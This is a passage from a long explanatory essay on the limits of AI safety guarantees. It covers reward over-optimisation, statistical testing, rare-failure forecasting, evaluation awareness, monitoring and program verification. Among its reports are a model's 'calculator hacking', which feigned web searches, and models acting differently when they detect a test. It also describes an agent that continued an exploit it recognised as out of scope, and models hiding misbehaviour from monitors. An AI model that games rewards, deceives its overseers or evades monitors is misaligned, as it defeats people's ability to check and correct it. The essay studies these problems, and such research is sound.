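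Training usually shifts a policy gradually. Suppose the original model gave these answers as often as they appear in the comparisons. We can model the shift by multiplying each answer's original probability by $e^{k \times \text{score}}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. A larger $k$ means stronger optimisation. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the original model, averaged over the policy's own answers.

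| $k$ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of invented studies | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.4% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 3.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 21% | 1.74 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 94% | 4.75 | 0.06 |

At first the score and the true reward rise together, because the policy gives fewer vague answers. Then the score keeps rising while the true reward collapses, which is called *over-optimisation*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this generally happens because people rate answers from one distribution and the optimised policy produces answers from another. Optimisation also favours answers whose scores are too high, so scoring errors that were rare in the data can become common in use.

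Two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change of policy raises the average of one while lowering the average of the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a proof that, if policies can choose actions at random, two functions are unhackable only when one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. So almost any error in a reward model makes over-optimisation possible, though the proof doesn't show whether training will find a policy that exploits the error.

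### Measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers can't ask people to rate every answer during training, so they usually use a large "gold" evaluator in place of the true goal. Leo Gao and colleagues established the basic pattern this way in 2022: the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

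Recent experiments show the same pattern with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rubric scores, which grade an answer against a list of criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

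Choosing the most accurate reward model doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories and used them to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, which on the usual Elo scale means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

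The two kinds of judge also differed in how Raychev and colleagues trained them, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. The gold evaluator was a language model trained on Reddit votes, and a check with a different model as judge was inconclusive. A policy with a high gold rating may also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

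### What extra assumptions buy

Assumptions about how people err can rule out the possibility that they want the opposite of what they choose. If people err at random, and less often when more is at stake, then someone who picks A nine times in ten wants A. But many human errors are systematic. Under this assumption, a learner would conclude that a smoker who lights up on nine days out of ten wants to smoke, even if the smoker wants to quit. A learner can allow for known biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises "normative assumptions" because behaviour alone can't supply them.

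The assumption that people usually choose what they want is uncontroversial, and it is enough to interpret many everyday choices. It is least reliable when a system can influence the people it learns from. If a system shows people manipulative advertisements and assumes they choose well, it will conclude that they wanted whatever they bought.

Observing behaviour in several environments can show which results people care about. For example, seeing if an expert uses the short cut during a dry summer would show whether the reward came from dry ground or mud. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that, if people always act optimally, seeing them in enough environments leaves only harmless ambiguities. But observing people in more environments doesn't show whether they do act optimally. Someone who wants B but always picks the option she likes less does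 so in every environment, so seeing her in more of them wouldn't reveal that she wants B.

Direct questions provide information that choices leave out. Asking people about gambles can show how much better they consider one outcome than another. But an answer is also behaviour, and someone who wants B may say that she wants A. To learn goals from answers, we have to assume that people know what they want and report it accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their values vary with question order. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that using AI systems may change the values people report, so the intended goal may change after training.

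### Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

Developers often penalise KL divergence so that the policy stays close to the answers people rated. In the invented-study example, stopping at 0.39 nats gives an average true reward of 0.79, while continuing to 9.1 nats gives 0.06. Knowing when to stop is difficult because developers can see the score but not the true reward.

Aouad and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the amount of data. In a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that a policy can improve the average true reward by at most

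$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a typical prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence. If $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

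In their experiments over that range, the best gold reward closely followed a curve of this shape. But they used the gold evaluator to find the best stopping point, and a developer has no such evaluator for the true goal. A tighter limit can also give worse results. When Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with one judge, the weakest gave the highest gold rating.

A KL limit can also fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, and that the very high scores are all errors. A policy can then give answers with scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave like the original model. This raises the average score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats, but does not improve the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso,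 2024) proves that such policies exist whenever the scores are "heavy-tailed", meaning that the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, but they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. Capping the scores prevents the extreme failure but not ordinary over-optimisation, as the example with a maximum score of 5 shows.

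Zhu, Jordan and Jiao limit optimisation in another way, using a pessimistic estimate that lowers the scores of answers the comparisons cover poorly. An answer citing an invented study that won its only comparison would lose most of its score, while a correct answer with 10,000 comparisons behind it would lose almost nothing. They prove that the policy's loss falls inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. The proof requires the comparisons to cover good answers well enough. The policy will also tend to avoid new kinds of answer, even when they are better.

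### Learning what raters would say

None of these methods ensures that a system acquires the intended goal, because training may produce a system that pursues something else even when the reward is right, as in CoinRun. But a learner can predict what raters would say about cases like those they have rated. This is an ordinary PAC problem, and developers can test the predictions on comparisons held out of training. For example, Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator agreed with 79% of held-out Reddit votes.

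Developers can also keep collecting ratings as the policy changes. At $k=2$ in the example, about a fifth of the answers cite invented studies, so a few dozen new comparisons would probably correct the reward model's scores for those answers. This works because the raters usually prefer the correct answer. If they can't tell that a study is invented and like answers with citations, more ratings will only make the reward model better at predicting their preference for answers that cite invented studies.

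## How much can testing show about a trained system?

Even when training comes with no guarantee, a developer can test the finished system before releasing it. Suppose the tests are independent, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and the developer recognises every failure. If the system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean result is therefore good evidence against any $p$ that would have made it unlikely. Setting this probability to 5% gives

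$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$ (the *rule of three*).

So after 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take more tests. To rule out an average of one failure a day, the developer needs 30 million clean tests, three times the number of daily uses. Ruling out an average of one failure a year takes about 11 billion.

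The formula is the PAC bound for a class that contains a single rule. The size of the class doesn't matter because the developer settled on the system before seeing any test results. If the developer fixes each failure and runs the same tests again, a clean result means much less, because the system has been changed to pass those particular tests. A judge who notices only half of all failures raises the limit from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

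### Life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider systems such as flight controllers, which may be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is about one failure every 10 billion hours on average. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

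One possible way around this is to extrapolate from how fast the software improves as programmers remove bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but failures would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

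Another is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failures is once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not show one. The independence assumption is also doubtful. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

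The same mistake is easy to make with an AI system and its monitor. If a model fails once in 10,000 requests and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in 10 million requests. That estimate is right only if the monitor catches this model's failures as reliably as it caught the failures used to test it. A disguised request that causes the model to fail may well cause the monitor to miss the failure too.

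Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough for the flight-control standard. Developers can also run many tests of a language model in parallel, but language models have so many users that the number of tests needed is still very large. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

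### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can distinguish a query with a one in a million chance from one with a one in 100 chance, even if the model passes a single test on both.

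They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries. Each elicitation probability $p$ has a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls linearly as $\psi$ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, where such linear tails are common.

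For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest query has a probability of one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). A straight line through the two scores means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the riskiest query's probability by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Riskiest query expected | Basis |
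|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | test |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% | forecast |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of comparisons, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

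Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would make them useful to an attacker. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

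The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. The experiments extended the line to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. Deployed models can receive billions of queries a day, and attackers change their queries when they find something that works.

Using repeated sampling to estimate how likely a request is to elicit a harmful answer takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to each of five small models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures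 were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Angell and colleagues reduce the sampling needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correcting for the change. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully one time in ten, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely from the original model. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then about $0.1 \times 1/10{,}000$, or one in 100,000. This technique, called *importance sampling*, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original, because the estimate will probably miss any kind of failure that the altered model hardly ever produces.

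Their results also show that a test's outcome can depend heavily on its exact wording. They had another model reword the requests without trying to break the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Using estimates for 30% of the reworded requests, they predicted the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately. But the split was random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new subjects.

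A tester without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, and generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. If each stage keeps the top tenth, a response reached after four stages has a probability of about one in 10,000. They used this method to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 tests. But they generate the prompts artificially from a second model's vocabulary, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how often people will see these failures.

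The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI. They took conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies. The researchers used this method to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and committed to the predictions before looking at the real rates.

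Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

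Simulation doesn't remove the limit set by the rule of three. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### When behaviour depends on signs of being tested

Even realistic questions are little help if a system behaves differently when something about the situation suggests a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint, proves what follows under three conditions:

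- The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour may depend on signs that are correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.
- The possible systems include at least two that behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere.

Two such systems produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so the evaluator cannot tell which one they have, however they analyse the results. Passing the test shows only that the system is one of those that would behave this way under the test, and these may include both systems that behave well everywhere and systems that do not.

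The proof is short because the third condition assumes most of the conclusion. But the theorem identifies a problem that the rule of three leaves out. If every test carries the same sign, 30 million clean tests show how the system behaves when the sign is present. The developer still knows no more about how it behaves without the sign than after the first test.

A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Every test layout has guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. In 100,000 test runs, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

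The theorem applies to ordinary fragility as well as strategic behaviour. An agent that had simply learned to navigate by guardrails, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right, would also do well in tests and badly in use. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that a system that passes its tests is probably deceptive. The paper uses a small language model to show that such conditional behaviour is possible, but this is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

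If the signs are weak, behaviour can't differ much between tests and use. Let $I$ be the information, in nats, that everything the system observes gives about whether it is in a test, when tests and real use are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If $I = 0$, the system behaves the same way in testing and deployment. If $I = 0.005$ nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. For very rare failures, however, the bound requires tests to be almost perfectly realistic. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, $I$ must be no more than $5\times10^{-13}$ nats.

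### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Researchers call this dependence on signs of testing *evaluation awareness*, although they often measure something slightly different, such as whether a model can recognise a test or mentions one in its reasoning. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in standard tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. The tests included mathematics problems, coding problems, and alignment tests for reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) or scheming, using scenarios that Bronson Schoen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

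| Measure | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 identifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 62–76% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

The first row shows that standard tests are very easy to recognise. The separate copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". If a model can distinguish tests from real use this well while it is working, $I$ is at least about 0.56 nats. The bound is then above 100%, so it does not rule out completely different behaviour in the two settings.

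A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act on that recognition. The other two rows address this more directly. Graders judged that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. Both measures rely on the model's written reasoning, so they miss any influence the model doesn't write down.

An experiment that Großmann cites suggests that awareness of evaluations can also distort scores. Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts describing how evaluations work, and the models then refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. A developer who looked only at those scores might conclude that the models had become safer in general.

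### Narrowing the class

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues built simulated conversations from real ones, and all three measures of awareness in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. On standard tests, the measures were often hundreds of times higher than in real use.

Agents' work is harder to simulate because the files and online services they use change as they act. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the responses of these tools, and tested it on coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell simulated continuations from real ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of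 online services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A more capable judge or the agent under test might still find differences.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to recent private conversations. Misbehaviour rates predicted from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent OpenAI data. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to identify common problems, but these older chats contain little of the work agents now do.

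Another response is to examine the system's internal activity as well as its outputs, since two systems that act alike in a test may differ internally. Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators should use this evidence, but doesn't claim that present tools are good enough for guarantees. The paper does not measure how far such evidence narrows the class. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature, described in the fourth section, is an encouraging example. But the misaligned models they examined also misbehaved openly in tests, so their experiment doesn't show whether the feature would reveal a model that behaved well until it was in use.

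A model's written reasoning can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that it would continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Its actions alone would not have shown that it had recognised the limit.

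The measured benefit of reading the reasoning is less clear. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict rates of misaligned behaviour. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Großmann also cites studies in which training against monitors encouraged models to hide misbehaviour, and in which monitoring was less reliable when agents knew about it.

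Monitoring real use avoids the need to imitate it. The rule of three then applies to real uses, and a busy system can have 30 million of them in three days. By checking real conversations, OpenAI found that calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. But Großmann reports that recent audits of monitoring systems in use found behaviour the systems did not cover and ways for models to evade them.

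Monitoring also finds a failure only when it happens, which is acceptable for a wrong calculation but not for an irreversible action. A system's behaviour may depend on a condition that has not yet arisen, as with Goodman's "grue". If an agent would misuse administrator access but has never had it, three days of clean records give no information about what it will do once someone grants it.

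## Can inspection of the finished system prove what training cannot?

A developer can read a finished system's code and weights as well as run it. Each test checks only one input, but reasoning from the code can establish a property for every input. For example, the code of the filter in the first section shows that it declines everything. Computability theory limits this method, since no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

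### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Suppose a program $D$ always gave the right answer. We could then write a program $G$ that takes another program's code and uses $D$ to check whether that program halts when run on its own code. If $D$ outputs "halts", $G$ runs forever, and otherwise $G$ stops. When we run $G$ on its own code, $D$'s answer about $G$ is wrong either way, so $D$ can't exist.

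We can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, so halting is confirmable in the sense of the first section. Running forever is not confirmable. If it were, we could run both confirmation procedures side by side until one succeeded, and this would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose the property is "never outputs the password", and let $q$ be a program that does output it. Given any program $p$ and input $x$, we can write a new program that first runs $p$ on $x$ without showing any output, then behaves like $q$. If $p$ never halts on $x$, the new program never outputs anything, so it has the property. If $p$ halts on $x$,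 the new program outputs the password, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem rules out a procedure that gives a correct answer for every program. It does not rule out a proof about a particular program, or a procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" or handles only programs in a restricted language. It also applies only to a program's behaviour, so a simple search can still determine whether the program's text contains a delete command.

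*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such theorems and concludes that they "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is correct if the guarantee must cover arbitrary programs, but developers choose which programs to build. The survey's table also marks some well-known claims as unproven, including that people could not interrupt an advanced AI system.

### What finite evidence can establish

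In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether to allow each one to run. Every decision needs a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. The submitted programs can run for any length of time. Pérez-Acle examines three rules.

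| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whichever value a secret has | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

For the prohibition, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden operation. The gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. But a program that runs $p$ on $x$ and then performs the forbidden operation complies exactly when $p$ never halts on $x$, and no procedure can confirm this for every $p$ that never halts on $x$.

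The first section treated "never reveal a secret" as a prohibition because it counted only leaks that appear in the output. Pérez-Acle's rule is stricter because it also covers what an observer can learn from a program's silence. Suppose a program publishes 0 if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first runs $p$ and publishes 0 only if $p$ halts. If $p$ never halts, the program violates the rule, but an observer can't confirm this because the program might still publish 0 when the secret is 1. Compliance is no easier to confirm, since a program that runs $p$ and then publishes the secret complies only if $p$ never halts.

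The third rule, which requires an answer to every request, is also harder to check than its version for a single request, where one answer proves compliance. A program that answers request number $n$ only if $p$ has not halted within $n$ steps complies with the rule exactly when $p$ never halts. If a program instead runs $p$ to completion before answering anything, it violates the rule exactly when $p$ never halts. Certificates therefore cannot confirm either compliance or violation in general.

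Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a rule about a program's visible behaviour if and only if some finite record of that behaviour always shows when the rule has been met, and an algorithm can list all such records. Rule writers can use this test to choose rules that can be confirmed. "Publishes a signed record before acting" can be confirmed because nothing the program does later can undo it, but "never acts without authorisation" cannot, because a later action could still violate it.

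Even a very short program can be hard to certify. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since the eighteenth century, is that no such number exists, so the program breaks the rule "never open the safe" only if the conjecture is false. Nobody has found a counterexample below $4\times10^{18}$, and the program passed all of Pérez-Acle's tests, the longest of which ran for a million steps. A certificate of safety would prove the conjecture. If someone proves the conjecture, the gatekeeper could use that proof to certify the program.

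Every sound set of rules for certifying safe programs also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, opens the safe, which is the forbidden act. If the rules certified the program, it would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rules would be unsound. Sound rules therefore never certify it, and it searches forever without opening the safe. This argument shows that the program is safe, so we can add a rule that certifies it, but the same construction then gives another safe program that the extended rules don't certify.

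### Time limits and approved lists

If programs may run for at most $T$ steps, a gatekeeper can decide all three rules by running the program for $T$ steps on each relevant input, provided the third rule covers only a fixed number of requests. Pérez-Acle proves that any check that is always correct must take a number of steps roughly proportional to $T$ on some programs, which is about as long as running them in a sandbox. One such program runs the gatekeeper's check on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. If the check finishes early enough, the program still has time to make it wrong.

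This is also why the finite size of real computers helps little. A program with 100 bits of memory has $2^{100}$ possible states. A checker that is right about all such programs needs on the order of $2^{100}$ steps for some of them, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

A gatekeeper can avoid this cost if it doesn't have to classify every program. Let $O$ be the set of programs it must admit and $P$ the set of all programs that comply. It needs only a set $A$ with

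$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

and may refuse everything outside $A$. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some program can decide membership of such an $A$. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, $A$ only has to be confirmable. For example, $A$ could contain only programs that load a number and return it. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel works on this principle, admitting only the extension programs it can prove safe. *Proof-carrying code* does too, as each program arrives with a proof that a simple checker can verify.

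The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for all possible machines with three, four and five states, using a simple list that admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in that machine. The list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to see how often the problem arises without an adversary. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, and those that did usually did so early. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The results exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, and random instructions may not resemble what an AI assistant writes. The results suggest that hard cases are rare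 unless someone looks for them, but this offers little reassurance if the assistant itself might look for them.

For the secrecy rule, the test still wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs, however long it ran. The rejected programs publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so one output is longer than the other whenever the test stops.

### Building from proved parts

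*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems whose properties follow from their design. A developer starts with a few components that have a given property and a few operations that preserve it. All of the infinitely many systems that can be built from these also have the property.

The paper assumes that a program, called a *judge*, can decide whether any given output is acceptable for a given input. It also assumes that the operations preserve the property and that every system halts, so that the judge has an output to check. A standard neural network always halts because it does a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps. An agent that runs a network in a loop may never halt, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

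With a judge, the developer can make any halting network safe by replacing each output the judge rejects with a default it accepts. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the judge, because this filter works whatever the network has learned. Nobody has a judge that can reliably identify dangerous outputs, and one trained on examples would have the limits described in earlier sections. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that a system may lack a property even if the property is decidable.

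The second assumption can also fail. Two programs that always halt will still halt when run one after the other, but two harmless programs may be harmful together, since each one's answer can contain half of a dangerous recipe. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal whose value falls the longer the system runs. That guarantees halting only if the system pursues the goal, while an external counter halts the system whatever it pursues.

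### Claims of general impossibility

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that halting does not solve the problem. The preprint accepts that an exhaustive search can verify a single finite system. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds in all finite structures, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. The conclusion depends on that assumption about self-rewriting systems, whereas Melo and colleagues need proofs only for the systems that developers build.

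The preprint also models self-improvement as an update rule that turns each system into a successor. The main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, no program can decide for every system whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. This is a correct application of Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even when we know a system is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be safe.

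That step fails in the paper's example, where "safe" means answering every input and the update deletes every answer except the one to input 0. No successor answers every input, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The hard part was deciding whether the original system was safe, but the conclusion is about systems whose safety is already known.

A system can have certified lasting safety even if it never stops changing, contrary to another of Gumbau Mezquita's claims. Suppose an update deletes most answers of any system that answers 0 to input 0, and adds 1 to every answer of any system that gives input 0 a different answer. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. A system that begins by answering 1 to everything will answer 2 to everything after one update, then 3 after the next, and so on. It never stops changing, and we can easily prove that it always answers.

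Developers can also control which updates take effect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) analyses a gate that accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version is better by a chosen measure. Such a gate rejects real improvements that nobody has proved. The paper adds that its limits do not rule out self-improvement.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues in the preprint that any supervisor able to verify an advanced AI system must be equally advanced, and therefore equally unverifiable. Yao (2025) reasons similarly in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*. But a supervisor can require the system to supply a proof, which a short program can check line by line, however hard the proof was to find.

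Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and claims that safe networks form a set of measure zero, so a network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being safe. The paper gives each network a safety margin that varies continuously with its weights, and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least $\varepsilon$. The proof then claims that arbitrarily small changes to the weights of any safe network can push its margin below $\varepsilon$. This contradicts continuity. If a network's margin is $2\varepsilon$, all networks with nearly the same weights have margins above $\varepsilon$, so the set of safe networks has positive measure. In Yao's own experiment, which used simpler models and a different definition of safety, 186 of 50,000 random models (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If the safe models formed a set of measure zero, the expected number would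 be zero.

### Proving bounds on a neural network

A trained network of fixed size, given inputs of fixed size, is a finite object, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Verification is difficult because there are so many cases to cover. A typical problem is to prove that some output stays within a limit for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel.

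Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which compute a weighted sum and replace it with 0 if it is negative. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It computes

$$a = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = a + b.$$

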